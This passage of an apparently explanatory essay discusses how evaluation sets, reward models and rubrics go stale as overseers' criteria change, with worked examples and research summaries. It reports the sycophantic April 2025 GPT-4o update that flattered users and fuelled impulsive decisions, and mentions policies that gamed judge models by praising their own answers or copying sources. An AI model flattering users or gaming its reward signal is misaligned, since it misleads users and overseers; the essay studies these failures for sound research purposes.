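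Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. These failed by the benchmark's own standard, and better tests would have caught them. Others worked but were badly written, which no stored test checked for. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so a developer who moves from asking whether a patch works to asking whether a project would accept it could end up preferring a different model.

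The gap shows how large the error can be when someone uses an old score to judge models by new criteria. It isn't evidence of criteria drift, because the maintainers had presumably cared about code quality all along. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt with no chance to respond to a reviewer, so the gap may be smaller for newer models or with feedback.

In April 2025, failing to test for one criterion led to a problem that millions of people could see. On the 24th and 25th, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on the 28th.

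OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. The offline evaluations, which run a model on stored datasets covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the user trial than to the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

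No evaluation in the release process tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The trial with users was unlikely to detect it either, because the trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and flattery can improve all of these. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a training signal, so the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to get favorable votes. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

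Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early.

This was mostly a failure to test a criterion that the overseer already had, but the goal had also changed somewhat. OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. Flattery does more harm in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet, so the criterion deserved more weight than before. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't inspect the evaluations that looked good.

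### Two models and two sets of criteria

A team that adds a missing criterion has to compare new scores with old ones. Suppose the overseer has a large evaluation set of papers for models to summarize. Under the old criteria, a summary passes if it is accurate and short. Under the new criteria, it must also state the uncertainty in the results. The table gives the percentage of each model's summaries that pass.

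| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 52 |
| New model | 72 | 66 |

Last year's report gave the old model a score of 70, and this year's gives the new model 66. A reader who compares the two reports will conclude that the system got worse by 4 points. The new model scores 2 points higher than the old one on the frozen set and 14 points higher under the current criteria. An overseer choosing a model today should use the comparison under the current criteria.

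It is tempting to ask how much of the fall from 70 to 66 is due to the model and how much to the criteria. There are two ways to get from one corner of the table to the other. Changing the model first and then the criteria gives

$$66 - 70 = (72 - 70) + (66 - 72) = 2 - 6$$

Changing the criteria first and then the model gives

$$66 - 70 = (52 - 70) + (66 - 52) = -18 + 14$$

Depending on which change is counted first, the new model added either 2 points or 14, and the new criteria removed either 6 or 18. Both calculations are correct, and they differ by 12 points because 18% of the old model's summaries were acceptable except that they hid uncertainty, compared with 6% of the new model's. If the new criteria had lowered both models' scores equally, the order would not matter.

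Averaging the two orders favours neither and gives +8 for the model and −12 for the criteria, which add up to −4. This kind of average, called a Shapley value in game theory, is a reasonable way to divide up a total, but the new model is not 8 points better under either the old or the new criteria. A report should give both the 2 and the 14, and include the average only as an optional extra.

The frozen set understated the improvement here, but it can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Suppose the new model had kept its summaries short by cutting caveats, and hid uncertainty in 24% of them. It would still score 72 on the frozen set, the same gain of 2, but only 48 under the overseer's current criteria, a drop of 4.

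In practice, teams often have only the 70 and the 66. To find the 52, someone has to grade the old model's summaries by the new criteria, which is possible only if the team saved the summaries or can still run the model. The 72 is hard to find because it requires grading by the old criteria, and a person who has learned to notice hidden uncertainty may not be able to ignore it again. Their score may fall somewhere in between. A fixed program or an unchanged judge model with the old instructions doesn't have this difficulty.

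### Why rankings can outlast labels

The best evidence that stale labels may do little harm comes from information retrieval. Researchers in that field compare search systems on *test collections* of documents, queries and stored judgments of which documents are relevant. The TREC workshops, run by the US standards agency NIST, have produced many of these collections, usually with one assessor per query. In a sense every such collection is stale from the start, because another assessor would have given different labels.

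Voorhees (1998), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, reasoned that a collection can still be useful if modest changes to the labels don't alter which of two systems scores higher. Voorhees reported that substantially different sets of judgments produced very similar rankings of the systems.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a 2019 collection of 43 queries that researchers still use heavily. Eight academics who study search served as new assessors, with two judging the documents for each query. In the table, overlap is the share of judgments that the assessors had in common, and rank correlation compares the system rankings before and after relabelling.

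| Study | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Voorhees | 0.36 | 0.890 |
| Parry and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.897 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems and counts how many pairs stay in the same order ($C$) and how many swap ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 0.897 means that about 95% of system pairs kept their order, even though the assessors agreed on less than a sixth of their judgments.

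This result is less surprising than the overlap of 0.15 makes it seem, because Parry's assessors used four grades of relevance, whereas Voorhees's judged only whether a document was relevant. When Parry and colleagues reduced their grades to two, the overlap between the original and new assessors rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. The newer study therefore confirms the earlier result on a finer scale, but doesn't show that rankings stay stable when assessors disagree much more than they did in Voorhees's study.

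The assessors often disagreed because they imagined different searchers. For a query about the speech disorders that cerebral palsy can cause, one assessor imagined someone worried about a brother or sister. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between them, and rejected almost every document.

Rankings survive this sort of disagreement because it doesn't favour any system. Suppose relabelling reverses each verdict with probability $e$, whichever system produced the output. A system that used to pass a fraction $p$ of the tasks will now pass, on average,

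$$p' = e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

If $e$ is 20%, a system that scored 70 will score 62 on average, and one that scored 60 will score 56. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the order stays the same. With more tasks, the scores get closer to these averages. The order also stays the same if a change lowers every system's score by the same amount. Parry's assessors tended to give lower grades than the original assessors, so most systems' scores fell, but the ranking changed little.

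When an overseer adopts a new criterion, the reversals fall on outputs that lack the new property, which some systems produce more often than others. In the summary example, the criterion about uncertainty lowered one model's score by 18 points and the other's by 6, and it would do the same on a set of any size. Adding tasks reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it only makes the measurement of an uneven change more precise.

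The retrieval studies swapped assessors whose views had not shifted in a common direction. They are good evidence that a ranking will hold under a new judge with different tastes, but weak evidence that it will hold once an overseer starts to care about something new. The exceptions in Parry's results fit this account. Rankers built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed position the most, and some rankers that used GPT-4o dropped significantly.

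### When a test collection expires

Parry and colleagues suspect that a heavily used test collection eventually stops being useful. Researchers keep the methods that score well on it and train new systems to imitate old ones that did, so systems may gradually learn the original assessors' personal readings of the queries. To see how close the collection was to that point, the team ranked the documents by the new assessors' average grades, as if those assessors were a search system, and scored the ranking against the original labels.

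The human ranking scored 0.81 out of 1. A careful person who reads a query differently from the original assessor can't be expected to do much better, just as the checker that agrees with today's overseer can't get past 94%. The best systems had already reached 0.78 to 0.80, and the statistical margins were too wide to separate them from the people. Parry and colleagues conclude that a collection expires when systems match people on it, however old it is, and that further gains on this one may not mean a system is better in any way that matters. They had to relabel the collection to find this out, which was expensive, and they don't yet have a cheaper test.

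### Testing on monthly snapshots

Another approach is to use more than one evaluation set. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams train a search system once and the organisers test it on a series of later collections. The main data came from the French search engine Qwant. Each month had its own documents, queries and labels, and the organisers inferred the labels from users' clicks. The teams trained on data up to February 2023, and the organisers tested the systems on each month from March to August.

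The ranking of the web search systems stayed close to the March ranking, with a correlation of 0.930 in May and 0.893 in August. But the top three systems in August had been in the opposite order in March, so a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the best system stays the same. In a smaller competition on scientific papers, the correlation between two collections about a month apart was only 0.500, so roughly one pair of systems in four swapped places. The earlier test had only 99 queries, so some of the reordering may be due to chance.

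Scores from different snapshots aren't comparable on their own. One keyword-search system in the science competition went from 0.102 to 0.292 though the system was unchanged. Cancellieri and colleagues therefore also compare each system with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, on the same new documents and queries. The leading system in August scored 0.381, down from 0.487 in March, while BM25 fell from 0.282 to 0.254. The system's lead over BM25 shrank from 73% to 50%, so harder material can't account for the whole decline.

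BM25 works here much like a control item, but it can't isolate a change in people's criteria. The documents, queries and users all change from month to month, and a click is a rough sign of what someone wanted. Snapshots are a good test of whether a system will keep working for later users, but they can't show whether those users want something different from earlier ones, because nobody judges the same result twice.

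### Reasons to keep the old set

Replacing a set every month also loses an advantage of a frozen one, which lets a developer compare today's model with a score from two years ago even if the old model is no longer available.

A frozen set is also good at catching accidental damage. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, separate this use, known as regression testing, from ranking models and from measuring what the field can do. In their example, a small model drops 20 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test after its developers refresh the training data. The developers can tell that something has broken even if they doubt that the test measures knowledge well. For this purpose, the overseer's old criteria work as well as the new ones, as long as they stay fixed.

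A fixed set also makes it harder to redefine success after the results come in. A team whose new model scores 66 when the old one scored 70 has a motive to add a criterion that the new model meets. Sometimes the new criterion will matter, as with the uncertainty in the summaries, but outsiders can't tell it from an excuse just by looking at the change. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it published the number of faulty tasks and worked examples of the faults, which gave other people some evidence to check.

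### Reporting two scores

A team can keep these benefits and still measure its current goal if it numbers each version of its criteria and records the changes, as software developers do with code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page includes such a record. On 12 February 2026 the research group upgraded the tools and limits it gives to models, called the result version 2.0.0, and ran key models again. The models' scores improved significantly, so the default graph leaves out earlier results. The group also lists smaller changes by date and marks which ones shouldn't affect the scores.

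Epoch uses versions to track how it runs the test, and the same kind of log would work for criteria. Each entry could give the new wording, the date, and the outputs that prompted the change. A log matters even more when a program rewrites the rubric during training, because there may be no one who remembers why a criterion appeared.

When a team introduces a new version of an evaluation set, it should score some old models on it and keep publishing the old scores for a while. METR did this for its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizons of models released since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the original tasks and every 131 days on a larger set. The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models went down. Joining old scores for the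 old models to new scores for the new ones, as in the comparison of 70 with 66, would have hidden this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still shows both versions, although the original stops with models from November 2025. Supporting two versions indefinitely costs money, and a few models scored on both are enough to link them.

Two scores are still not enough if the people applying the criteria have changed without anyone recording it, so the evaluation also needs control items. METR's study of maintainers included 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They may have become stricter or been inconsistent, or the artificial setting may have made them less willing to accept patches, since they couldn't run the usual automatic tests. METR included no human patches that the projects had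 once rejected, so the direction of the reversals can't distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear how to use such a figure to adjust scores. METR divides by its figure of 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Adding back the missing 32 percentage points would give 66%. Dividing assumes that the maintainers' extra harshness removes the same share of every group's acceptances, while adding assumes that it removes the same number of points. Control items of varying quality would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

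Both corrections also assume that a change in the judges affects all models in the same way. The correction that Chen and colleagues applied to Arena subtracts the drift shared by other fixed models, and it worked because nearly all of them did drift together. It would fail in the summary example, where the old model lost 18 points because of the new criterion. The correction would add 18 to the new model's 66 and give 84, but the new model's score under the old criteria is 72. Control items can correct for a judge who has become stricter with all models. If the overseer has added a criterion that some models meet and others don't, the team has to grade both models' outputs under both sets of criteria.

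## Reward models trained on earlier judgments

A stale reward model does more harm than a stale evaluation set, which gives a misleading score but doesn't change the system it tests. Developers train the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. If the overseer has come to dislike summaries that hide uncertainty and the reward model still scores them highly, training can produce more of them.

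### From comparisons to a policy

Each training example is a comparison with a winning output $y_w$ and a losing output $y_l$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the recorded winner wins with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Developers adjust the reward model to make this total as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the total loss if the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the loser two points above the winner, so training mostly corrects the comparisons that the model gets wrong.

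Suppose the outputs come in just two styles, A and B, and A wins a share $p$ of the comparisons. The total is smallest when the predicted probability equals $p$, which happens when

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A style that wins half the time gets no lead, and one that wins 80% of the time gets a lead of 1.39.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write high-scoring outputs. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy maximises the average of

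$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low $\beta$ therefore magnifies the effect of small differences in reward. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) used $\beta = 0.1$ for language models in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. At that value, a lead of 0.62 in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward style over the other by almost 500.

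### Unfamiliar outputs and changed judgments

During training, the reward model's scores may keep rising while the overseer likes the outputs less and less. This can happen for two reasons.

The policy's outputs may no longer resemble those the overseer judged. Suppose that in the labelled comparisons, the summary with more findings usually won, and no summary had more than six. The reward model may then give a very high score to a summary with forty findings, and training may push the policy towards such summaries. The overseer would have rejected them even when the labels were collected, but the comparisons included none like them. Researchers call the change in outputs *distribution shift* and the exploitation of the resulting errors *overoptimisation*.

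The other possibility is that the overseer's judgments have changed. The reward model may then predict January's judgments perfectly but get today's wrong, even on outputs in its training data.

Having the overseer judge stored pairs again can distinguish a change in the overseer's goals from a change in the outputs. If the verdicts stay the same but the reward model does badly on new pairs, the problem is the change in outputs. Both changes can happen in the same project.

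The remedies differ because each training example depends on both the policy and the overseer. The probability of a given example is proportional to

$$P(x)\;\pi(y_w \mid x)\;\pi(y_l \mid x)\;P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x)$$

The policy supplies the two middle factors and the overseer supplies the last. Sampling fresh outputs updates only the middle factors. Many developers save money by having an unchanged judge model label those outputs, in which case the last factor still dates from when the judge was calibrated. Asking the overseer to relabel stored outputs updates only the last factor. Having today's overseer judge today's outputs updates everything in the new comparisons, but the old comparisons keep their old labels.

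### Correcting for unfamiliar outputs

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more labels of the original kind don't fix distribution shift. A reward model generally can't reproduce human judgment exactly, and training makes it most accurate on outputs like the labelled ones, which came from the starting model. The best fit for those outputs is usually not the best fit for the policy's later outputs. The estimate is therefore *inconsistent* in the statistical sense, meaning that even with unlimited labels it converges to the wrong reward model for later training.

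Their correction reuses the old labels and gives each comparison a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

A comparison gets more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting model to write its two outputs. The weight does not include the overseer's factor, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the full ratio. This cancellation is valid only if the overseer would still judge the pair the same way.

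If style A used to win 80% of comparisons and would now win 30%, the weights would need an extra factor of 0.375 (0.30/0.80) for each old comparison that A won and 3.5 (0.70/0.20) for each that B won. These factors would correct the old labels exactly, but calculating them requires knowing the 30% figure, and finding that takes fresh judgments.

On summaries of Reddit posts, a small language model trained with the correction beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training, with a larger reward model standing in for the human judge. The weights' contribution is less clear. To stop a few examples from dominating, the team raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns even a weight of a million into about 1.01. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. A version that kept the original reward model,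 and only measured the penalty from a more recent policy instead of the starting one, scored 67.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't need a corrected reward model.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model to disregard the differences between labelled and unlabelled kinds of text. With labels only in English, this raised its accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese answers from 62.1% to 66.1%. Their guarantee on the error assumes that one true reward applies to both kinds of text, so it does not hold if the overseer's goals have changed.

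Many developers work in rounds, each time sampling outputs from the latest policy, labelling the new pairs, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each. They compared training the reward model on the latest round alone, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on all the data so far. Using all the data worked best, probably because it gave the reward model the most to learn from. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

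All the labels in this experiment came from one fixed reward model, which stood in for human labellers. Labels from the first round were as correct as those from the fourth, so keeping them was unlikely to do harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence for pooling labels across rounds only when the overseer's standard stays the same.

Wolf and colleagues also found that once a policy had overoptimised an early reward model, further training with better reward models often failed to correct it. Restarting from the original model in each round was more reliable. A policy trained for months on an outdated standard may need a restart for the same reason, although the experiment didn't test that case.

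### Pooling old and new comparisons

Suppose the overseer of the paper summaries has stored 1,000 comparisons between style A, which states findings flatly, and style B, which states how certain they are. Style A won 80% of the 700 older comparisons, but 30% of the 300 made since the overseer began to care about uncertainty. The last column of the table shows how often the policy would write in style A after training, assuming it started by using each style half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1.

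| Comparisons used | A's share of wins | Reward gap (A minus B) | Policy's use of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 80% | +1.39 | Over 99.9% |
| All, counted equally | 65% | +0.62 | 99.8% |
| All, old ones weighted at 0.2 | 45.9% | −0.16 | 16% |
| New only | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

Pooling gives A $0.8 \times 700 + 0.3 \times 300 = 650$ wins out of 1,000. The reward model therefore scores A higher, and the policy ends up writing almost nothing else, although the overseer now prefers B in 70% of comparisons. The new labels cut A's reward advantage by more than half, but this hardly affects the policy because A still scores higher than B.

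With a weight of 0.2, the old comparisons count as 140, of which A won 112. A's share of wins becomes $(112 + 90)/(140 + 300)$, or 45.9%, so the reward model now favours B, as it would with any weight below about 0.29. Training one reward model on each batch and averaging their scores would still favour A, by 0.27.

A routine accuracy check could miss the problem. On a random sample of the stored comparisons, the pooled reward model will pick the winner about 65% of the time, which may seem acceptable for judgments of taste, but it will be right on only 30% of the comparisons the overseer makes today. Developers should therefore test a reward model on the latest comparisons and report that result separately.

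In this example, it would be best to drop the old comparisons of these two styles. Three hundred new comparisons are enough to estimate the current gap with a standard error of about 0.13, so its sign is clear. With only ten new comparisons, three of them won by A, the standard error would be 0.69 and the gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2.2 to +0.5. The overseer would then have to weigh the noise in the small new sample against the bias in the large old one, and giving the old labels partial weight is a reasonable compromise.

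### Discounting old comparisons

Son and colleagues build this compromise into *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward, so an output that training has made more likely has, in effect, a higher score. Stale labels then affect the policy directly. Their version, *non-stationary DPO*, multiplies each comparison's contribution by a discount that depends on its age:

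$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time step of comparison $i$, $T$ is the current step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, comparisons from the latest step have weight 1, and the weight halves about every 14 steps. It reaches 0.2, the weight in the pooling example, after about 31 steps, and 0.006 after 99.

They also prove a bound on the policy's *regret*, which is how much expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for the overseer's current preferences:

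$$\text{regret} = \tilde{O}\big(d\, B^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\big)$$

$d$ is the number of features the policy uses, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $B$ limits how far the preferences have moved in total. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. If $B$ stays the same, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons, while standard methods that assume fixed preferences need four times as many. The proof covers only a simple class of policies, and it requires some comparisons from every time step and a known $B$, which sets the value of $\gamma$.

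A fixed $B$ suits an overseer who changes once and then settles. If the overseer keeps changing at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$, because the proof assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per step. The bound then grows like $n^{1/4}$, so it guarantees nothing, though the method might still work well.

The team tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, a reward model called PairRM labelled the earlier comparisons and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones. The researchers then measured how often the trained policy agreed with ArmoRM about new pairs. In the experiments with a sudden switch, discounting beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points when the switch came late and most of the labels differed. The policy's accuracy stayed above 50% in the ArmoRM test, which shows only that it did better than guessing.

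In another experiment, the labels moved gradually from the survey answers of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting scored above 60% and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences had changed, made little difference. When preferences didn't change, discounting did no harm.

In a third experiment, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and the researchers set $\gamma$ using the known date of the switch. An overseer whose criteria have drifted won't have that date. A rough guess at $\gamma$ may be good enough, because in a small artificial test the method's accuracy stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

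In all these experiments, the researchers simulated drift by changing the source of the labels, and no labeler actually changed their mind. *PEARL* (2026), a newer method for handling changing preferences, also relies on simulation. Its main experiments invert the rewards of a fraction of users all at once, although the paper notes that real preferences typically change gradually. A further test spreads the change over three rounds of training.

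Keswani and colleagues' kidney study provides some evidence from real people. They trained a Bradley–Terry model on each person's choices from one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted weights were both relatively unstable, the model's errors increased with the number of choices since training. The increase was significant for three of the four sessions they trained on and narrowly missed significance for the other. Constant noise would make these people hard to predict without making the errors increase.

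Fatigue could also explain the growing errors. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent choices when someone has changed their mind, and using training methods that tolerate noise when someone is merely inconsistent. Discounting an inconsistent person's earlier choices throws away useful data.

Age is also a crude measure of staleness. When the overseer of the paper summaries began to care about uncertainty, most old comparisons between an accurate summary and an inaccurate one remained correct. Discounting by age reduces their weight along with that of the outdated ones. If the overseer had only raised the threshold, every comparison would still be valid and discounting would not help. Son and colleagues varied the share of labels that changed, but their method gives all comparisons of the same age the same weight. An overseer who knows what changed could instead relabel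 the pairs in which only one summary hides uncertainty and keep the rest at full weight.

### A fitted evaluator and 63 scientists

Zhang and colleagues had real people return to judge the choices of a model fitted to earlier ratings. In each of two rounds, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and a repeated control idea from a published paper. The six came from a pool of 100 that a language model had written for the participant's field. Another language model scored the pool on the same eight properties the researchers used.

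For the first round, the team combined the eight scores using weights it chose and selected the top ideas. It then fitted the scoring to the first-round ratings and used the fitted evaluator to select six ideas from the same pool for the second round. This evaluator learned from ratings instead of comparisons, but like a reward model, it predicts what people will like from what they liked before.

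On ideas left out of the fitting, the evaluator's error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted the eight properties equally. After the team subtracted each scientist's own change on the control idea, ratings of the AI ideas fell by 0.16 points from the first set to the second, on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval for the change, −0.77 to 0.45). Before that adjustment, ratings of the AI ideas had risen by 0.29 points, but ratings of the control idea had risen by 0.44 over the same period. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fitting a system to one snapshot of human judgment produced only transient gains.

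The results are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The interval includes 0.29, so all of the original gain could be real. The rise in the control could be due to chance (P = 0.12), and the P value ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 depending on how outliers were handled. Each scientist also had only one control idea, and the changes in those ideas' ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Subtracting such a noisy number from each person's result can easily hide a gain of 0.29. Four control ideas per person would have roughly halved the noise from this source, but the team didn't want to lengthen a survey that already took 20 to 30 minutes.

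Other ratings in the study suggest less drift than the control does. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, so the scientists rated those twice too. Among the ideas that appeared in only one round, the second set scored 0.57 points higher than the first. The overall gain was 0.29, so if every idea counts equally, the scores of the repeated ideas changed by about −0.03. This estimate is rough because the overlap varied from person to person, but if the scientists had become more lenient in general, the repeated ideas should have scored higher too.

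A separate group of 24 researchers rated all seven of their ideas twice, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that repeating the survey doesn't by itself raise ratings. The small rise is also weak evidence against a general rise as large as 0.44.

The word "transient" doesn't fit either, because the weights on the eight properties did not change significantly. If the scientists only became more generous overall, the fitted evaluator would still rank the ideas correctly, so it would not have gone stale. The comparison between rounds would have overstated its benefit from the start.

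A different mismatch may have limited the evaluator's performance. The team fitted it to first-round ratings from 41 faculty members, but 42 of the 63 people who completed both rounds were postdocs, graduate students or research staff. Most of the second-round judges therefore had no ratings in the data used to fit the evaluator that selected their ideas.

The study also had no group whose second-round ideas came from the original weights. With such a group, both groups would have drifted together, so the difference between their second-round ratings would have measured the benefit of fitting, and the study would not have needed a control idea. Zhang and colleagues propose such an experiment, with another group that receives ideas chosen to go against the first-round ratings.

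## Rubrics rewritten automatically during training

A reward model applies the standard in its training labels until someone retrains it. A rubric is a list of sentences, so a language model can rewrite it during training. Since 2025, several research teams have built systems that do this, some at every training step. These rewrites keep the rubric current with the policy, but it may still not reflect changes in the overseer's goals.

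### Why a fixed rubric stops teaching

In these systems, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, often eight, and a judge model scores each one against the rubric. A training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each output with the rest of its group. An output with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

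Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

If the policy writes eight short, accurate summaries of a paper, each scores 1 under the overseer's original two criteria. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing. If the criterion about uncertainty is added with a weight of 2 and five of the summaries meet it, those five still score 1 and the other three score 3/5. The advantages become +0.77 and −1.29, respectively, so the policy can learn from the summaries again.

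*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion *saturated* when every output in the group gets full credit for it. A saturated criterion adds the same amount to every reward, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a system that trained its rubric writer on a fixed schedule, all outputs received the same reward in 27–32% of groups up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000.

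Saturation, where a criterion no longer separates the outputs, is different from staleness, where the overseer no longer cares about the criterion. Accuracy may be saturated and still be what the overseer cares about most, while a 150-word limit may separate the outputs well long after the overseer has stopped caring about length.

A fixed rubric can also miss faults that nobody foresaw. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) mention policies that learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge model.

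### Adding criteria from comparisons

OnlineRubrics, a method proposed by Rezaei and colleagues, starts with a rubric that people wrote for each prompt. At each training step, the current policy writes eight answers, and an older version of it writes another eight. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria. The judge then scores the policy's answers on both the human-written criteria and the new ones.

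They justify this with a bound on how far training goes in the wrong direction:

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le C\,\|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that the true criteria would produce, $g_R$ is the update from the written rubric, $w_I$ holds the weights of the missing criteria, and $C$ depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion with its correct weight lowers the bound. But the proof assumes a fixed list of true criteria, and adding a criterion that isn't on the list raises the bound by that criterion's weight. The bound gives no reason to expect that a language model will write criteria that are on the list.

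A model with 7 billion parameters won 55.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, an automated test of general answers, after training with the added criteria, compared with 46.4% after training with the human rubrics alone. When the test corrects for answer length, the gain shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it may come from longer answers. On new prompts with human-written rubrics, the score rose from 61.0 to 63.2.

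*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses evolving rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, a language model searches for material on each question and writes permanent criteria from it. During training, the same language model reads all the policy's answers to a question along with what the policy found. It adds positive criteria for strengths or new facts and negative ones for faults, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The system then drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. Of the rest, it keeps those on which the answers' scores have the highest standard deviation.

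The evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with the permanent criteria alone, and the gap widened as training continued. This is useful evidence because people wrote or verified the benchmarks' rubrics.

Neither method helps everywhere. When Tian and colleagues adapted the DR Tulu method to writing video scripts, it scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for a fixed rubric. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested OnlineRubrics on medical questions. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 12.6 before training, 15.8 after training with fixed human rubrics, and 5.9 after training with OnlineRubrics. With a model twice the size, OnlineRubrics and fixed rubrics scored about the same. Both teams were testing these as competing methods and may have tuned them less than their own.

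### Training the rubric writer

EvoRubrics trains a rubric generator alongside the policy. Both use the same language model, with a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. At each step, the policy writes several answers and the generator writes several rubrics. A judge then scores every answer under every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts. The first three measure how widely the rubric spreads out the answers' scores, how much its criteria differ from one another, and how closely it resembles a human-written rubric for the same question. The fourth measures how much the policy's answers improve, as scored by the human-written rubric, after the policy revises them with the new rubric as a guide.

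On difficult medical questions, the smaller model scored 20.8 with this method and 15.8 with the fixed human rubrics. Ding and colleagues also tried a version that never saw a human rubric. It scored 18.9 on the same questions but did much worse on other tests:

| Training of the smaller model | HealthBench Hard (medical) | RaR-Medicine (medical) | FollowBench (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 15.1 | 47.8 |
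| Fixed human rubrics | 15.8 | 11.4 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics with human rubrics | 20.8 | 16.4 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without them | 18.9 | 11.3 | 34.5 |

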